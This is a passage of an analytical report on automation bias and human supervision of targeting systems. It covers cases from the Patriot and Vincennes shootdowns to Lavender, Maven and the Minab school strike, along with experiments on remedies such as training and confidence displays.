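The unanswered IFF query was weaker evidence than it may have seemed to the crew. The computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying something as a missile, so the missile symbol and the missing reply were not independent evidence. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises dealt with generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have put the crew's own lives at risk if the computer was right.

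Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, points out that the operators could have overridden the machine and that writers often cite the case as an example of automation bias. The crew did make a commission error. But on the narrow definition that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, an error counts as bias only if evidence against the machine was available, and this crew had very little. They might have asked headquarters, through the neighbouring battery, about the track, but only a crew that expected the computer to make mistakes would have thought to use part of its minute that way. The shootdown is therefore better evidence about supervisors who lack independent information than about those who have it.

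The American investigation, by Central Command, reached a milder conclusion. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of them concerning how the Army had programmed, equipped, trained and instructed the battery. The two findings are compatible, because a crew can follow all the rules and still be a poor check on the computer if following them means trusting the computer.

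The sources do not make clear whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also say that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. But Hawley writes that the system remained in automatic mode after the Tornado was lost, which suggests that Patriot units were already using that mode. The mode may have made little difference for this crew, because they believed the symbol and would have had no reason to withhold a launch order or stop an automatic launch. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

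### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted someone to take a second look before it fired again. According to Hawley, the batteries kept their launchers on standby. This in effect put a human back in the loop, because the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was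 real. Two Patriot missiles were fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Hawley, the tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" and wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The commanders had put a real barrier between the software and the launch, but the director removed it without realising that this amounted to approving the attack.

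The two accounts don't fully agree. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, and notes that Central Command did not explain how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, so the operators were not looking at the aircraft. The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. His account explains the error, and he was well placed to know, since he led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and the events he describes bore out that warning.

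If the track did come from interference, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence of a missile than the operators thought. If a report from one battery is ten times as likely when there is a real missile as when there isn't, two independent reports multiply the odds of a real missile by 100. But if the same interference reached both radars, or if the second crew was more inclined to see a missile because it had heard about the first report, the second report adds almost no evidence.

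Hawley also reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. He thought this was unfair and calls it hindsight bias, because the board already knew which signals on the director's screen had mattered. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

According to a report by the US Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire. The other nine targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of those nine engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500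 sorties.

About 18 per cent of the targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft, even though it destroyed only one aircraft per 20,500 friendly flights, because those flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The operator needs the 18 per cent figure, since she has to decide only after the system has declared a threat. The error rate also differed between the two types of alarm. Nine of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real missiles, but the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. With hindsight, a well-calibrated crew would have trusted ballistic-missile alarms far more than anti-radiation-missile alarms, but crews had no such figures before the war.

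Neither rate measures how well the crews supervised. That would require the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified but the crews decided not to shoot, which the Defense Science Board does not give. The crews caught 98 per cent of the errors if there were 98 such aircraft, but none if there were no such aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, which suggest that crews, or luck, sometimes prevented a mistake.

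The Board traced the shootdowns to IFF equipment that had also performed very poorly in exercises, to weak links between air-defence units, and to largely automatic operation, in which operators learned to trust the software. It thought a heavy missile attack would require operating this way. Hawley agrees that crews must sometimes let the software work, because people who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. In such an attack, most alarms would be real and hesitation would get people killed, so the crews' trust would have roughly matched the software's reliability. The Army had prepared the crews for those conditions, but almost everything in the sky was friendly in the war they were sent to.

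The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode over about 20 years. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly too fast for a human to manage each step. The Army was impressed, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. A 2002 manual cited by Kahn and colleagues made automatic engagement the default. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that after the shootdowns the Research Laboratory's team found the crews' actions unsurprising, because the crews had acted as their training and commanders had taught them to.

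The remedies also had drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the effect of the extra check was never tested. The Army later accepted that the system is not always right and taught trainees how to question its classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as expected.

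### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. As Kahn and colleagues recount, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship a year earlier. The crew reported that a military aircraft was descending, but the plane was an Airbus airliner and was climbing.

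The Navy's investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led in 1988, supports only part of the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The recorded data were accurate and showed the aircraft climbing and answering on the IFF channel that civil aircraft use. But military aircraft can also answer on that channel, and Aegis did not show the crew what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgement.

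The crew made an early mistake that led to others. An operator reported a military IFF code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airliner's departure airport, which Iranian military aircraft also used. His colleagues came to believe that they faced an F-14 fighter, and at least one of them then called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude rose. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious effort to make the evidence fit what the crew expected. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

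The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. The crew misread correct data, and no machine had given them a "civilian" label to reject. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so officers had to compare successive numbers on a small one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. More automation, such as an automatic notice that the aircraft was climbing, might have saved it if the crew had believed the notice. The Tornado's crew, by contrast, would probably have lived if the battery had doubted its computer for a little longer.

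### Petrov and the false missile alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a supervisor who caught a machine's error. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched missiles. Three weeks earlier, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was a false alarm. Coco contrasts his caution with the excessive trust of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

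They may have differed in temperament, but their situations differed too. In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. Oko had reported only five missiles, and he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds. Ground radars showed nothing. He also thought the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service.

| | Patriot crew facing the Tornado | Petrov |
|---|---|---|
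| Time to decide | About one minute | Several minutes |
| Plausibility of the alarm | One missile flying at a radar looked like a normal attack | Five missiles looked too few for a first strike |
| Other sources | An unanswered IFF query and no wider air picture | Ground radars that showed no missiles |
| View of the machine | Training had taught them to trust it | He doubted that it was ready |
| Cost of waiting if the alarm was real | The missile might hit the battery | Soviet leaders would lose some of their warning time |

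Petrov's most useful knowledge was his idea of what a real attack would look like, which came from outside the warning system and didn't match the alarm. A briefing could have given the Patriot crew similar knowledge, such as which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire and which route friendly aircraft took back to the nearby base. The Army's generic training gave them much less to compare the symbol with. They would also have needed time and permission to act on a doubt, so better briefings alone might not have saved the Tornado.

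One correct decision is weak evidence that Petrov was a reliable supervisor. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have missed a real attack. Petrov described his choice as close to a guess. He gave his account long after the event, and his memory may be no more reliable than that of the airline pilots after their false fire warning. His strongest reason was the absence of radar contacts, because it didn't depend on his judgement of the system or of American strategy.

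### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis, which have similar capabilities, to argue that an organisation's rules can create or restrain automation bias. In their account, the Army relied more on the machine, while the Navy relied more on its operators. The Army's manual made automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on what critics called "rote drills". In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft that Aegis has detected, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may well be faulty and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to the unidentified contact.

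The contrast in rules is convincing, but its effect on safety is harder to establish. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that ship's crew had learned. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about a month, and Aegis shot down one airliner in its first years of service. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked in combat and how many real threats it faced. Patriot crews also had to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for several people to confer.

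Adding people did not reliably help either service. Two batteries and a command centre all misidentified the F/A-18, and on the Vincennes one operator's mistaken code persuaded the officers around him. The Navy's advice to send aircraft is better, because a pilot who can see an airliner has information that doesn't come from the radar. But this requires aircraft nearby and time for them to arrive, and the Patriot battery in Kuwait had neither. For crews without time, the same Navy manual says that if the correct IFF response does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following that rule would also have fired on the Tornado, because no correct IFF response came from it.

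## Reports from targeting systems in use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Investigators of the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns had recorded data and could question the crews, and their governments published the main findings. Israel and the United States have published nothing comparable about the targeting software they have used in war since 2023. Outsiders know about it from anonymous insiders, official statements, leaks from unfinished reviews and calculations based on the number of strikes.

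### What each kind of source can establish

An intelligence officer who speaks anonymously knows what she did and which rules she worked under, but much less about other units. Officers who talk to journalists are also probably more critical of the war than those who don't. Her account is most useful on the rules, because many colleagues worked under them and could contradict her.

Official statements are also most reliable about what the rules are, since a leaked document could expose a false claim. They rarely describe how staff apply the rules on a busy night. Their exact wording matters, because a force that can truthfully deny an accusation outright will usually do so.

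People who leak from an internal investigation may have seen logs and interviews that journalists can't get. But they choose what to pass on, and they may want the blame to fall on another office or on a contractor. Until the force publishes the evidence, nobody else can check how well it supports their conclusions.

Strike counts are easier to confirm but are little guide to how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. A commentary in War on the Rocks on the American war with Iran divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That assumes one person made every decision in turn, starting when the war began. If 50 teams had split the same targets over the three days before the war, each team would have had 3.6 hours per target. The true figure could also be lower than 86 seconds, because reviewers have to look at the nominations they reject too.

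### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His investigation appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and high scorers became potential targets. Fortune could not verify the claims because the officers were unnamed. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 people.

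At first the army used the list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, it let officers adopt the list automatically, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, according to a passage of the investigation that iSideWith republished. From then on, officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. An extract in Longreads (2024) describes one officer who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male.

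Many outlets have repeated the 20-second figure, but they all seem to rely on one or two people. The extract attributes it to one officer. A news story about the same six interviews, reposted by Ednews, quotes a Lavender user who gives the same figure and may be the same person. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general. The testimony is good evidence that such reviews took place, but weak evidence of how common they were.

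The officers also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and that the army knew this. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If the hand-checked sample contained 400 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. How the checkers defined an error is a greater source of uncertainty. According to Fortune, the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, and a checker who accepted such records as evidence of militancy would have counted similar people as correctly marked. None of these accounts establishes how many people on the list the military attacked, so 3,700 is not a death toll.

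A check of the target's sex would have caught very few of these errors, because it exposes an error only when the software has marked a woman. Suppose that 5 per cent (an invented figure) of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women. Even the most careful officer would then miss 3,515 of the errors, and the share of wrong names on the list would fall from 10 per cent to just over 9.5.

### Individual bias and policy in Gaza

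Most of what the officers described follows from this procedure, even if they didn't trust the machine too much. Ednews quotes one Lavender user who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone who says this knows they aren't checking the machine's decisions. The army had apparently chosen to have only nominal supervision.

The testimony also suggests that some individuals trusted the system. Another officer had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. A soldier who has just lost friends is a poor judge of who should die, so the officer may be right, but the machine could still be wrong too often.

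Haste doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. The officer with "zero added-value" handled dozens of targets a day, but 60 reviews of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. The officer may have had other duties, or may have seen no reason to look longer when the army didn't ask for it. Showing individual automation bias would take evidence that officers approved wrong targets even when they had the raw intelligence and time to read it. The six officers said the army had stopped requiring them to read the raw intelligence.

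The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian newspaper.

| | The officers' account | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people by their resemblance to militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| What it produces | A list that officers could adopt automatically early in the war | Layers of information, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
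| What the human checks | Mostly whether the target is a man, in about 20 seconds | Whether the target meets legal and other definitions, in an independent examination that IDF directives require |
| How the military weighs civilian deaths | Officials raised the permitted number, in some cases to hundreds for one senior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually |

Both sides could be right about the human check, because an officer can formally carry out an "independent examination" in 20 seconds. But they disagree about what Lavender is. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, yet scoring people on how closely they resemble militants is prediction in the ordinary sense. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large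 scale.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems. According to the commentary, the evidence still suggests that the tools were more about speed than accuracy. Logs of which files each officer opened and how many names each rejected would settle much of the dispute.

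A second Israeli system, called Habsora or the Gospel, marks buildings. It generates targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report that The Conversation summarises. The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, who said in a 2023 newspaper interview that the system produced 100 new targets a day, about half of which the military attacked, compared with 50 a year in the past. A former commander may exaggerate his army's output, but he has no obvious reason to make its review process look rushed. The share of targets left unattacked doesn't show how well officers supervised the system, because they may have rejected those buildings as mistakes or lacked the aircraft to attack them.

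Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Another of the four, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when a marked person returns home. An officer who confirms that a target is a man has not checked whether he is at home or who is there with him.

Later reporting put more of the responsibility on commanders. According to +972's follow-up article, officials had lowered the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This account draws on far more than six interviews, and it describes a rule, which is what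 insiders report most reliably.

Such a rule can matter far more than the quality of review. If a force carried out 1,000 strikes on people in their homes, with 100 targets wrongly identified by software and five bystanders killed each time, it would kill 5,100 civilians: 5,000 bystanders and the 100 misidentified people. A reviewer who caught every wrong identification would prevent 600 of those deaths, or about 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent would result from the decision about how many bystander deaths to accept. Software would still contribute to them, because it lets a force apply a permissive rule to thousands of targets a year rather than, say, 50.

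### Faster guns and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Most of the documented automation in Ukraine comes after a human has found a target. GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, passes reported targets to whichever guns are best placed to fire. The Times of London reported in 2022 that the program had cut the time from detection to attack from 20 minutes to one. It saved this time by assigning guns faster, which needn't affect how carefully anyone identified the target but does leave a drone crew less time to notice a civilian arriving.

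The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view drone steers by live video until impact, but jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears the ground. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone for the last seconds of the attack, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Developers and users have reasons to report good results, but even half that gain would make the technology attractive.

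The pilot chooses the target, so there is no machine label to defer to, but the pilot can lose the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. With a working link, the pilot can use those seconds to turn away from a soldier who is surrendering, or to correct software that has started to follow a different car. If the link is lost, the pilot who began the attack can no longer stop or redirect it.

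Better guidance also makes the pilots' own mistakes deadlier, because jamming had been protecting some of the people they misidentified. If pilots aim 20 of 1,000 drones at the wrong target, three of those 20 will hit when the success rate is 15 per cent, and 15 will hit when it is 75 per cent.

The company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked targets without a human operator, on a small scale. The claim depends on the company's word. Neither developers nor Ukrainian forces appear to have published how often such drones attack the wrong target, so there is much more public evidence about speed and hit rates than about human supervision.

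### Maven in the war with Iran

A speaker who had written a book on Maven said in a Carnegie Endowment discussion that every American combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field, had the system by 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks reported that Maven, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the war.

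The most detailed account of how staff used Maven is a Bloomberg investigation, republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes, according to officials, who did not say how long anyone then spent reviewing each target.

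Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this, since it places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Cooper's statement does not specify how many people looked at a target or what they looked at. If a wartime headquarters used Maven to replace 2,000 people with 20, as the 18th Airborne Corps exercises suggested was possible, it would lose most of the people who might know that a building had changed hands.

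### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

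By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible, and officials have blamed outdated intelligence. No public evidence at that stage showed that software had helped select the school. A wrong database entry can mislead staff without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the military's databases still placed it at its old address.

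Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's full investigation, that the school was entered into Maven with its outdated classification, along with other potential targets, and became one of those recommended for the first day. The officials did not explain whether the software or staff working in Maven had ranked it highly. The mistake came from people who had failed to update a record.

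Some retellings claim more than this. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* presents heavy reliance on AI as a finding of the Pentagon investigation, whose report nobody outside the Pentagon has seen. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes the account of preventable failures to more than two dozen officials. In the Los Angeles Times version, those officials gave background or described procedures, and an unstated number of other officials described the investigation.

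Those officials said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If staff expected warnings, they would have taken the absence of one as reassurance. Let $s$ be the share of database entries that are out of date and $q$ the chance that the software flags such an entry, and suppose that it never flags a good one. The chance that an unflagged entry is out of date is

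$$\frac{s(1-q)}{1-sq}$$

If 5 per cent of entries are out of date and the software flags nine in ten of them, an unflagged entry has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't look for such entries, the chance is 5 per cent. Staff who thought the software was flagging out-of-date entries when it wasn't would have underestimated the risk about tenfold.

If staff left the school's record unchecked because Maven raised no warning, that was an omission error. The school case also fits automation bias in the narrow sense better than the Tornado case did, because evidence against the machine's recommendation was commercially available. It is less certain that staff had easy access to it. NDTV cites a June report in The New York Times that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the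 commercial images, which showed the walls and markings by 2018. The military's imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show them.

In March, before the details about Maven emerged, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison with Ukraine is imperfect because a Ukrainian pilot normally sees the target on live video before committing the drone, while the staff who approved the Minab strike apparently relied on a record that was years old.

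Political leaders and senior officials had also weakened the review. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error. Because so many causes contributed, the leaked findings can't show that the school would have been saved if staff had used Maven more sceptically, or that the same staff would have spotted the error without Maven under the same deadline.

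Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The software can evidently do part of the checking that staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing. Staff now have better grounds for treating an unflagged target as sound, but it is unclear how much better, because the share of stale entries that the new functions miss is not public.

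The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July, citing CNN, that a related intelligence review had been delayed. By 21 September the Pentagon had still not released the investigation's report, which the officials said had been nearly complete for several months. That month, UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

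### A chatbot's mistake in a standard intelligence report

The staff who worked on Minab knew that they were using Maven, but in another incident that spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, apparently without knowing that the reason for boarding it had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four anonymous sources.

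Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

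The second step may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who is shown a chatbot's answer has an obvious reason to ask where it came from, but the same claim in a standard report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources. Suppose one standard report in 100 is wrong, compared with one in five unchecked chatbot conclusions. An officer who trusted standard reports the right amount, and mistook this document for one, would underestimate its chance of error by a factor of 20.

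That officer would not be showing automation bias in the usual sense, because she would think she was relying on a colleague. Distrust of machines, which Israeli personnel showed in the experiment with replica targeting software, would not help her unless she knew a machine was involved. The analyst is a clearer case of over-reliance, because the analyst used the chatbot directly and had the intelligence about the manifest to check it against.

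No published account gives the number of people who accepted the report, but enough did for preparations to reach an advanced stage. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. The analyst, whoever ordered the preparations and the staff who planned them had therefore all missed the error. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. It is not known why they looked again.

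Human review worked here, though late. It probably helped that boarding a Chinese ship is rare and dangerous, which gives senior officials a strong reason to check how good the intelligence is. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets hit in a day, and nobody could have given each of them the scrutiny the ship eventually received.

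One of CNN's sources said such tools had also invented information on other occasions since they spread through the government, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. This is an impression, and the civilian experiments give little reason to expect older analysts to be immune.

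Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government also use different tools and safety standards, and have no common standard for verifying the results. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore have no way to tell which conclusions came from a chatbot, or whether anyone checked them against the original intelligence.

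## Trials of ways to make supervision effective

After the Minab strike, Palantir changed its software to flag inconsistent intelligence. Researchers have tested other remedies, which change how people train, what they see on the screen or what they are held accountable for. Most of the trials used students, physicians or members of the public. The Israeli experiment tested explanations in replica targeting software, but it didn't measure how many errors personnel caught.

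### Training with machine failures

Telling people that a machine can fail doesn't seem to protect them much. The physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A more demanding approach is to let trainees experience the failures, which should give them feedback and make them better at recognising errors.

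In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

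In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only received the warning failed to notice in time, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced misses. The groups were tiny, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The drawback was that students who had experienced misses looked up about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported nothing wrong.

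When the aid missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the earlier miss. An analyst who passes over an unmarked launcher may never find out, so training may be her only chance to learn that lesson.

The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with roughly equal numbers from each group. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Analysts who train on lorries mislabelled as launchers will therefore probably get no better at noticing a school that the software has failed to flag. They need practice with both wrong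 labels and missed objects.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Even if they cannot prevent it entirely, a course that reduced missed failures as much as this one did would still be worth running. The trial does not show whether the benefit lasts, because the test took only 100 minutes and immediately followed the training.

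The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the nine earlier faults, against 49 per cent for those who followed it. A force could use the same kind of record to find analysts who check too little, before one of them approves a disastrous recommendation. It wouldn't find everyone at risk, because about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

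### Accountability for accuracy

Holding reviewers accountable is meant to give them a reason to check. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a experiment published by Skitka's group in 2000, in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable only for a separate tracking task didn't help. People apparently put their effort into whatever they had to answer for, so a headquarters that judges analysts by how quickly they clear the queue probably won't get them to catch more errors. Jovchevski and colleagues give no error rates for the experiment, and they cite an older paper that is sceptical of accountability as a remedy.

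The experimenters knew every right answer, whereas a commander usually learns of only a few errors, mostly strikes on civilians that became public. Analysts who are held accountable only for those errors can protect themselves by rejecting more proposed targets, real or not. A fair score would also count the real targets they reject.

Organisations can also discourage disagreement without meaning to. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreeing with the machine becomes burdensome if operators must justify at length any departure from its recommendation. A force could easily remove this particular incentive to agree by asking for one sentence of justification whether the operator accepts or rejects the recommendation.

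### A judgement before the label appears

Software could keep an analyst's judgement independent of the machine's by showing her a vehicle without the machine's label, recording what she thinks it is and only then revealing the label. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography experiment that used this order. Correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

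Recording an answer therefore doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The drone experiment, in which students answered before the robot gave its opinion, showed the same. Neither experiment included people who saw the machine's answer first, so neither shows how much worse people would do in that order.

In targeting, the record of an analyst's first judgement may be more useful than any effect that recording it has on her. A commander could see that she wrote "lorry" before she saw the software's label, "launcher", even if she then changed her mind. If this took an extra 20 seconds for each of 10,000 nominations, it would add about 56 hours of work, or seven eight-hour shifts. Recording a first judgement also can't help much when the software nominates a man from his phone records.

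### Confidence levels and explanations

Showing operators the machine's confidence is meant to help them spend their limited time on the doubtful cases. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels became better at following the AI when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. Written and visual explanations made no significant difference. Showing people the AI's past performance seems to have made them rely on it more even when it was wrong.

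Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

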